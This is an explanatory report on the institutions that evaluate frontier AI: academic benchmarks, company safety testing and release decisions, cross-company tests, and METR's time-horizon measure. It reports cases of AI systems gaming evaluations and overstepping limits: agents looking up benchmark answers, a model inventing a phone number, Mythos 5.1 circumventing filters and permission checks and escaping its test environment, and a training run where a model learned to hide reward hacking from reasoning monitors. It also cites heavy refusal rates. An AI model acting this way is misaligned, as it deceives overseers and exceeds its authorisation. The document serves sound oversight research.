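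More than a year later, in June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, still recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators, along with protection for whistleblowers. Several contributors, including Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, had worked on HELM and HAL, so they knew the problem first-hand and also stood to benefit from a solution. Strauss and colleagues wrote that year that companies working with academics usually restrict their access tightly and require approval before publication. The credits that OpenAI and Google gave HAL lower the price of testing, but they do not protect researchers whose tests break the rules.

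Restrictive terms probably affect the choice of tests more than the number of standing groups. Neither HELM's maintainers nor HAL's team cited these terms as a reason for stopping updates, and most of what the two leaderboards measure, such as coding or answering medical questions, is ordinary use. The terms mostly affect attempts to break safeguards, though some of that research still went ahead. Röttger and colleagues counted 13 datasets since August 2023 explicitly designed to draw unsafe answers from models trained to refuse. Their count leaves out any projects that researchers abandoned for fear of losing access.

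### Grants for new tests

Philanthropic funders have paid universities millions of dollars for evaluation research, largely to create new tests. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for evaluations of what AI models can do. Grants were typically $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Universities, nonprofits, companies and people who wanted to start new organisations could apply, though companies had to meet a higher standard.

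Open Philanthropy's call had three parts. The first was for benchmarks of agents' ability to do things relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, carrying out cyberattacks or undermining human oversight. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days. On many existing tests, a model that failed was probably safe, but one that passed was not necessarily dangerous, so it asked for tests on which a high score would be strong evidence of a real danger. The second part covered the science of evaluation, including how to predict the effect of better prompts, tools or further training. The third was for ways to give outsiders access without weakening a company's security, such as cryptographic methods that would let a company prove a test result without handing over the model.

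An earlier Open Philanthropy call, in November 2023, led to at least six university grants, worth about $8.3 million in total. The two largest were for tests of hacking ability, with $2,937,000 going to a Stanford team led by Liang (*Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*) and $2,077,350 to New York University (*New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). Princeton received $1,045,620 for software engineering tasks (*Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*) and $863,143 for a test of AI research ability (*Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark*). Arvind Narayanan, one of HAL's senior members, leads the second project. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* and *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* reproduce the funder's descriptions of the other two grants, worth $880,000 and $517,693.

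If Narayanan's project had spent its whole grant on computing, it could have paid for 21 rounds of HAL at the original price, but only two with eight repetitions each. In practice, salaries would take much of the money.

The purpose of the grants may matter more than their size. All six funded the development of a benchmark or, for Stanford's study of research ideas, a large experiment. None funded running a finished benchmark on each new model. The 2025 call did include shared infrastructure, such as moving good existing tests onto Inspect, the British institute's free software, which would make later runs easier. But its grants typically lasted two years at most, and a benchmark that takes a year or more to build needs most of its upkeep after the grant ends.

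### What universities contribute without routine testing

The shortage of standing groups may matter less if universities are better at inventing and criticising tests than at running them. HAL's team has roughly chosen to focus on inventing and criticising tests. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, including members of the team, argue that benchmarks increasingly miss what matters. A benchmark needs tasks with precise instructions and automatic grading, and developers can train models on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than models' usefulness in messier settings. Benchmarks can also understate ability, for example when an agent that could finish a task gets stuck on a website's check for human visitors.

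Their alternative is to give an agent one long task in the real world, let people help with incidental obstacles, and study closely what it does. They started a project called CRUX to do this regularly, with 17 collaborators from universities, government, civil society and industry. In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded after making two errors: it forgot where its login details were, which a person had to sort out, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

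The exercise cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The team told Apple about the method a month before publishing, because it could be used to flood the store with spam. A university group can afford a test like this of a frontier model without a large grant, and this one produced a specific warning that no coding benchmark score would have given. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reported a second CRUX study by July 2026.

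Open-world tests lack much of what makes a leaderboard useful, because each has a sample of one and another team could not repeat it exactly. If next year's model publishes an app with no errors, the cause could be progress, luck or a change in Apple's process. Kapoor and Kirgis's group accepts these limits and presents the tests as an addition to benchmarks.

University researchers have also found serious faults in existing tests. HAL's team examined its agents' records and found that some agents had searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the problem. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card, a failure that a simple accuracy score could hide. The team withdrew the results of one agent program for the airline benchmark because the program had received leaked test data. An agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the tasks in the original version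 of that benchmark.

An agent's success rate on single attempts can also overstate its reliability. On TAU-bench, a set of customer service tasks that includes the airline test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight attempts. If each attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The 25% figure means that the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle bookings would learn more from that pattern than from the 60% figure.

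Measurement research can also make testing cheaper. tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. It uses item response theory, which developers of school exams use to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak candidates. A small set of well-chosen questions can then predict the score on the full test. Academics also help build shared infrastructure, such as a database that the Technical University of Munich helped to lead. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how it converts results from 31 formats into one. If groups can reuse each other's results, fewer of them have to pay for the same test.

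This division of labour works only if somebody else runs the tests, and some evidence suggests that governments do. Open Philanthropy reports that the British and American institutes used several benchmarks from its 2023 call when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. One was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from Stanford. In the releases that Röttger and colleagues examined, developers were slower to adopt academic work. They used only 14 open datasets, and the popular ones were years old.

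## Evaluation teams inside the AI companies

Company staff can test a model during its training, before university researchers can buy access to it. They ran 68% of the evaluations in the 75 system cards. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside evaluators also tested several versions of the model, and their findings contributed to the launch decision.

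Safety evaluation was once just one part of the companies' safety research. A 2024 survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches, including safety evaluation. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind or Google Research, called safety evaluation a critical but developing field.

### From test results to a release decision

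Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to everyone but gave only vetted users access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's evaluators tested Mythos to find out what the model could do, and Fable to find out what ordinary users could get from it.

Anthropic's evaluators judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable. The model's hacking abilities had improved, so Anthropic widened the safety margin in its cybersecurity filters, although this blocked some harmless requests.

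Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, following a procedure set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already pose.

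OpenAI gives a larger role to an internal committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

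It is harder to tell who decides at Google DeepMind. The company tests for "critical capability levels", at which it believes a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils with a role in governing these risks, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes one internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility co-chair.

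Google publishes more about the tests themselves. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments of weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The report concludes that AI is automating some parts of Google's AI research, with humans still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. Google's staff are well placed to make this assessment because it is partly about their own work.

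xAI, which develops the Grok models, reported much less in 2025. It had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues found that it released Grok 4 that July without a model card, another name for a system card. A draft of the framework had set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4's hacking results exceeded them. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards.

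Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 10% for explaining how it decides whether to develop or deploy a model and 0% for formal risk reports to senior management. Yet xAI scored 75% for promising to disclose risks publicly, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. The case of Grok 4 is a reason not to treat such a promise as evidence of what a company does.

### What company records can reveal

Companies can watch their own staff use a model, which gives them far more observations than most tests provide. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Even more rarely, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own.

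These incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator who ran 1,000 ordinary trials would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case, and would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance. A test designed to provoke the behaviour could find it faster, but the evaluator would first have to suspect it. Outsiders do sometimes find such problems. One of Anthropic's testing partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

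Other facts appear only in a company's operating records. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months of contractors' exchanges with its models. Anyone who tested the public product in those months would have tested a different set-up, so even a thorough evaluation could have missed that the filters were off for contractors.

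Staff also know when a test was too weak, which a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its safety policy's online history (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models.

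### How a penalty taught a model to hide its shortcuts

In October 2026, Google published an example that depended on training records. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Sometimes the model finds a way to earn the score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a program only has to pass certain tests, the model might write in the expected answers instead of code that calculates them. Developers can penalise such shortcuts, but if the penalty also depends on what the model writes while it reasons, the model can avoid it either by not taking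 shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

The model in Google's example became less likely to mention its shortcuts during training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

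A rough calculation shows how misleading the first number is. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, of which it mentioned 89 and hid 11. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, mentioning about 80 and hiding about 46. Hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored only the words would have seen a 61% fall and probably concluded that the penalty was working. (The calculation is approximate because the 26% refers to signs of shortcuts, not confirmed cases.)

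In a comparable run after Google stopped making the model's reasoning visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this compares only two runs, and the affected run was small and not part of any production model. The example shows that such a penalty can teach a model to hide what it does, but not how often this happens in larger models.

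An outsider would have had little chance of discovering this. It required knowing that the penalty had reached the reasoning, a detail of the training set-up that the model's answers would not show. It also required the model's reasoning and solutions from the beginning and end of training, as well as the comparison run. In this case, outsiders had no released model to test. An outside evaluator given the finished model and its full reasoning might have found that it hid about a third of its shortcuts, but could not have known that the share had once been about a ninth, or why it rose.

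Outside testing can still reveal a related weakness. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark to measure it did not yet exist. Such a benchmark can show that a model is able to conceal things, but training records can help explain how it learned to. The public knows about the accident only because Google chose to publish it. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

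### The conflict of interest

A developer's financial interest in a release can bias an evaluation even if everyone involved is honest, because choosing tests and interpreting results often require judgment.

In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, for example, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored in a range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, saying that models now score too close to the maximum for the test to be informative and that the test used simulated targets instead of people. Both are good reasons to doubt the score. But Anthropic had chosen the test, and because of these doubts it did not have to conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

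The same difficulty arises with AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this ability, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. METR, an outside evaluator, later disagreed with the company about whether newer models had crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July already had, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data.

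Anthropic also controls when an outside review becomes compulsory. Its policy requires one only if the company has judged the model covered by a report to be past its threshold for automating AI research, and the report's public version omits so much that readers cannot assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the second condition applies. The trust can also demand a review at any time, which limits management's control.

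The companies' main argument for testing their own models is expertise. Their staff know how they trained the model, can examine its internal activity and can compare many versions of it. Anthropic also has some evidence that its staff can outperform a large group of outsiders. Its bug bounties pay outsiders to find ways around its filters. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological filters as all the bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October with an automated system. It tested the system against its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of bounties held between April and September. The comparison is demanding because hundreds of people had taken part in the bounty programme, but Anthropic designed it and judged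 the outcome.

The second argument is confidentiality, since full reports can contain trade secrets, personal information and details that would help someone make a weapon. Under its policy, Anthropic may remove such material from the public version, but it must note each removal and aims to give a brief reason. Confidentiality is a good argument for limiting what the public sees but a weaker one against outside testing, since Anthropic was able to show METR the private report.

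The companies also argue that named people are accountable for their decisions. Anthropic promises to show the full risk report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations of the policy anonymously. It also commissions an outside check about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the risk reports as a step towards transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

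Legal penalties could make the companies more accountable. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. But the fines could also lead companies to make vaguer promises to reduce their legal risk.

### What the companies promise about outside checks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% meant a framework met a criterion to the highest possible standard.

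| Company | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Treating risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The commitments to outside checks were especially weak. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, on letting outsiders repeat its tests of dangerous abilities, and OpenAI came second, at 25%. Both companies could choose whether to allow this. No company scored above 25% on having outsiders contribute to or check the design of its tests. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising that outside evaluators could write their reports independently and without suppression.

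These scores measure written promises, so a company with good practices and a vague framework will score badly. Google DeepMind, for example, got 10% for its commitments to outside review, but its report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. The standard is also deliberately high. A company that combined the best score on every criterion would get only 54% overall. The scoring involved judgment, and most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third. But all twelve companies scored zero on the same point, and that result does not depend on fine distinctions in scoring.

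Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its scores are out of date. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced the risk reports and the plan for outside review. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve reviewers. Under version 3.4, the latest as of 2 December, the reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. This comes close to the promise that all twelve frameworks had lacked, but it covers reviews of a report and does not commit Anthropic to letting anyone repeat the tests behind it.

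The same rewrite, version 3.0, also removed Anthropic's promise to pause development under certain conditions, whatever its competitors did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defended the change and welcomed the move towards outside review, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Stelling and colleagues credited Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, but found no such explanation when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025.

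### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way to separate the tester from the developer, by running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Both published their results that August. They gave each other API access and relaxed some of the outer safeguards so that the tests would measure the models more than the filters around them.

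Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for problems such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models from both companies except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

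OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them good at protecting confidential instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to break their safeguards. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements. Which behavior a company prefers may depend on whether it counts only correct answers or only errors. A rival's tests can reveal this kind of choice because the rival did not design its scoring around the model it is testing.

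The exchange did not remove the conflict of interest. Each company had a reason to make its rival look bad, and also a reason to go easy on it, because the rival was testing that company's models at the same time. Both published findings that favoured the other's models, which is some evidence that they were not trying to make each other look bad. The tests also came too late to affect the models' release, and testing through an API could not have revealed a training accident like Google's. It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's current policy excludes organisations with a conflict of interest from serving as outside reviewers, so a competitor would probably not qualify.

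## METR, a nonprofit whose main work is evaluation

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes started it after leaving a research job at OpenAI. It was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. It became independent under its present name in December 2023 and has kept testing new generations of models since then.

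METR's early research measured what agents could do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR also prototyped the approach behind the companies' safety frameworks.

### Staff and funding

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff. This is consistent with the range of 21 to 50 employees that Brundage and colleagues gave in January 2026. METR is much smaller than Britain's AISI, but it has the permanent engineers that HELM and HAL lacked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the organisation hired some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time and recruited researchers from leading doctoral programmes between March and June. METR also released Hawk, its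 software for running evaluations on a large scale, for others to use, including at least one government unit.

Donations provide most of METR's income. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Schmidt Sciences, which also funds HAL. AISI supports METR too, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The list of donors is fairly diverse but gives no amounts, so it is unclear how much METR depends on any one of them.

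METR takes no money from AI companies, unlike the specialist firms that charge them for tests. But it uses the companies' free tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Several companies have given it continuous free access for research, even when it was not evaluating a particular model. A company could withdraw this subsidy. In an earlier appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

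When it made that appeal, METR was willing to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, but it excluded senior decision-makers and required employees' donations to make up less than half of its funding. METR's current rule bars any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, such as when an employee asks a charitable fund or another person to give the money.

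The old limit allowed a serious conflict of interest, since an evaluator that received 49% of its income from company staff would have had a strong reason not to upset them. The new rule removes that risk, but METR loses potential donors who are well paid and understand its work.

### Competing with company salaries

Barnes used the same appeal to explain why METR needed more money to recruit. METR assesses companies' arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and developed its safeguards. To find the weak points in these arguments, METR needs people who follow the latest research closely, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

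According to Barnes's appeal, the main limit on METR's research was the number of excellent researchers and engineers it could hire, and fundraising partly limited recruitment. When companies raise their pay, METR needs more donations to hire the same number of people. Barnes was asking for money and had a reason to stress the problem, but the problem is consistent with the move of new AI PhDs into industry. METR still hired people in the spring of 2026, which it attributed to generous donors and strong interest from candidates.

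### How the time horizon works

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability, introduced in a March 2025 paper, is the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a human expert two hours, and when it succeeds it usually finishes several times faster than the human.

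METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR begins with tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of these tasks as quickly as possible. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the model.

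METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, the estimate is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5, which is 3 hours. Where it has no reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR's staff next choose and adjust the agent software on a small practice set, then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in total. They check the runs for cheating by the model and correct the scores.

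Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2, whatever the value of *k*.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the tasks become 16 times longer. So *k* is 1 and *h* is 4 hours, and the curve predicts the following results.

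| Time a human needs | Model's odds of success | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The 50% horizon is therefore 4 hours, and the 80% horizon is 1 hour. Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, so METR uses the curve that fits them best.

A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

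METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do an employee's daily work. The people it times are new to each task, like freelance contractors, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a computer cannot score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

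Keeping the measure up to date is difficult even for an organisation with dedicated staff. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every important model. Its May 2026 list had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some very old ones would have needed major changes to the software.

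### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and frontier models' horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Progress then exceeded forecasts, including one by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

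But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year. The interval was so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. METR explained in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Models with horizons of 15 and 50 hours would both complete nearly all of them, so their results would look similar. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

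On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and warned that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that frontier models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

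Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Timing three experts on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and more if some of them fail. An evaluator can save money by estimating how long a task would take, but then the scale depends on the estimates. Open-ended tasks also often need a person to judge the results. If models keep improving at the recent rate, tasks that are hard enough today could be too easy within a year.

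### How far the trend can be trusted

Outside researchers have used METR's data to check the measure, and the trend holds up better than the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Such an error hardly affects the doubling time because it moves every model's horizon by about the same factor.

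METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Including those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and its figures would understate the growth in horizons as well. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

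In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rapid growth of horizons through this lower range may have made models' progress at that time look more impressive than it was. Fithian found a nearly straight relationship elsewhere, so the flat stretch is not a reason to dismiss the growth from one hour to many hours.

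### Whether AI could supply the missing evaluators

If models can do a week of software engineering, they might also do some of the work that evaluators cannot find enough people to do. They already do parts of it. METR uses language models to flag possible cheating, which people then review, and Anthropic's automated system matched its bounty participants at finding ways around the company's biological filters. Models are especially strong at tasks where success is easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its code, and agents have completed tasks that would take people weeks. Evaluators could use agents with this skill to build and repair test software.

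Designing a good test is much harder for AI models. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who helped create HAL, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

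The way companies train models may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. An evaluation can run without errors and still fail to measure the intended danger, and researchers may not find out until they try it on several models.

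METR had found a similar weakness in AI agents during its risk assessment of early 2026. Besides benchmarks and information from the companies, METR used eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would act. Evaluators need similar judgment to choose which dangers to test for and to anticipate how someone might exploit a model.

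A model might also rate its own work above better work by people, and so approve a poor evaluation it had written. An evaluator would therefore need people to check the choice of tests and the conclusions, even if AI did most of the programming.

METR's own staff judged the evaluations that models designed, and METR has some interest in finding that its staff's expertise is hard to replace. But it also reported the models' strengths, such as the long programming tasks that agents completed. At the end of 2026, AI could probably help existing evaluators test more models, but it could not yet replace the experienced people whom Barnes found hard to recruit. Models may improve quickly at this kind of work too, but there is no established trend comparable to the one in time horizons.

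### Criticism of METR's ties

METR refuses money from AI companies but is still accused of being too close to them. In September 2026, some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading companies, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Critics had also singled out people at METR for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and treats catastrophic risk from AI as a major priority.

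These criticisms imply different biases. Ties to the companies might make an evaluator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make it too alarmed.

Some of the ties are personal. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts and discloses any remaining ones in its assessments.

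METR's ties to effective altruism include an appeal for donations on the movement's main forum. One reader there argued that METR might not be the best choice for individual effective altruist donors because it could raise money elsewhere. Its funding from the Audacious Project and several other donors supports that view. A wider range of donors makes METR less financially dependent on the movement, but it does not change the staff's beliefs or friendships.

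An adviser to ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence, makes a more fundamental criticism. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* argues that METR, Apollo Research and AISI lend AI companies credibility without being able to restrain them. The companies decide whether evaluators get access, when they get it and what they must keep secret, and then benefit from being tested by an apparently independent group. The essay reports that insiders said they could not criticise the companies publicly without losing access. It also quotes Barnes saying that METR's earlier work had not provided meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements limited whom METR could warn.

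The essay also argues that evaluations leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. If no law stops a dangerous release, a worrying result may change nothing. The essay's author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained.

Readers challenged several of these claims. One pointed out that laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 exist, and said that evaluators had helped get such rules passed. Another argued that lawmakers can require outside testing more easily if capable evaluators already exist. The claim that evaluations never constrain a release is also too strong if voluntary changes count as constraints, since developers have fixed problems that government institutes found before release. The author also had an interest, having suggested that donors consider ControlAI instead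 of evaluators.

The concern about access is harder to dismiss. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in the autumn of 2026 without pay and drafted its own summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of the published summary, but readers do not know whether Anthropic made any important changes.

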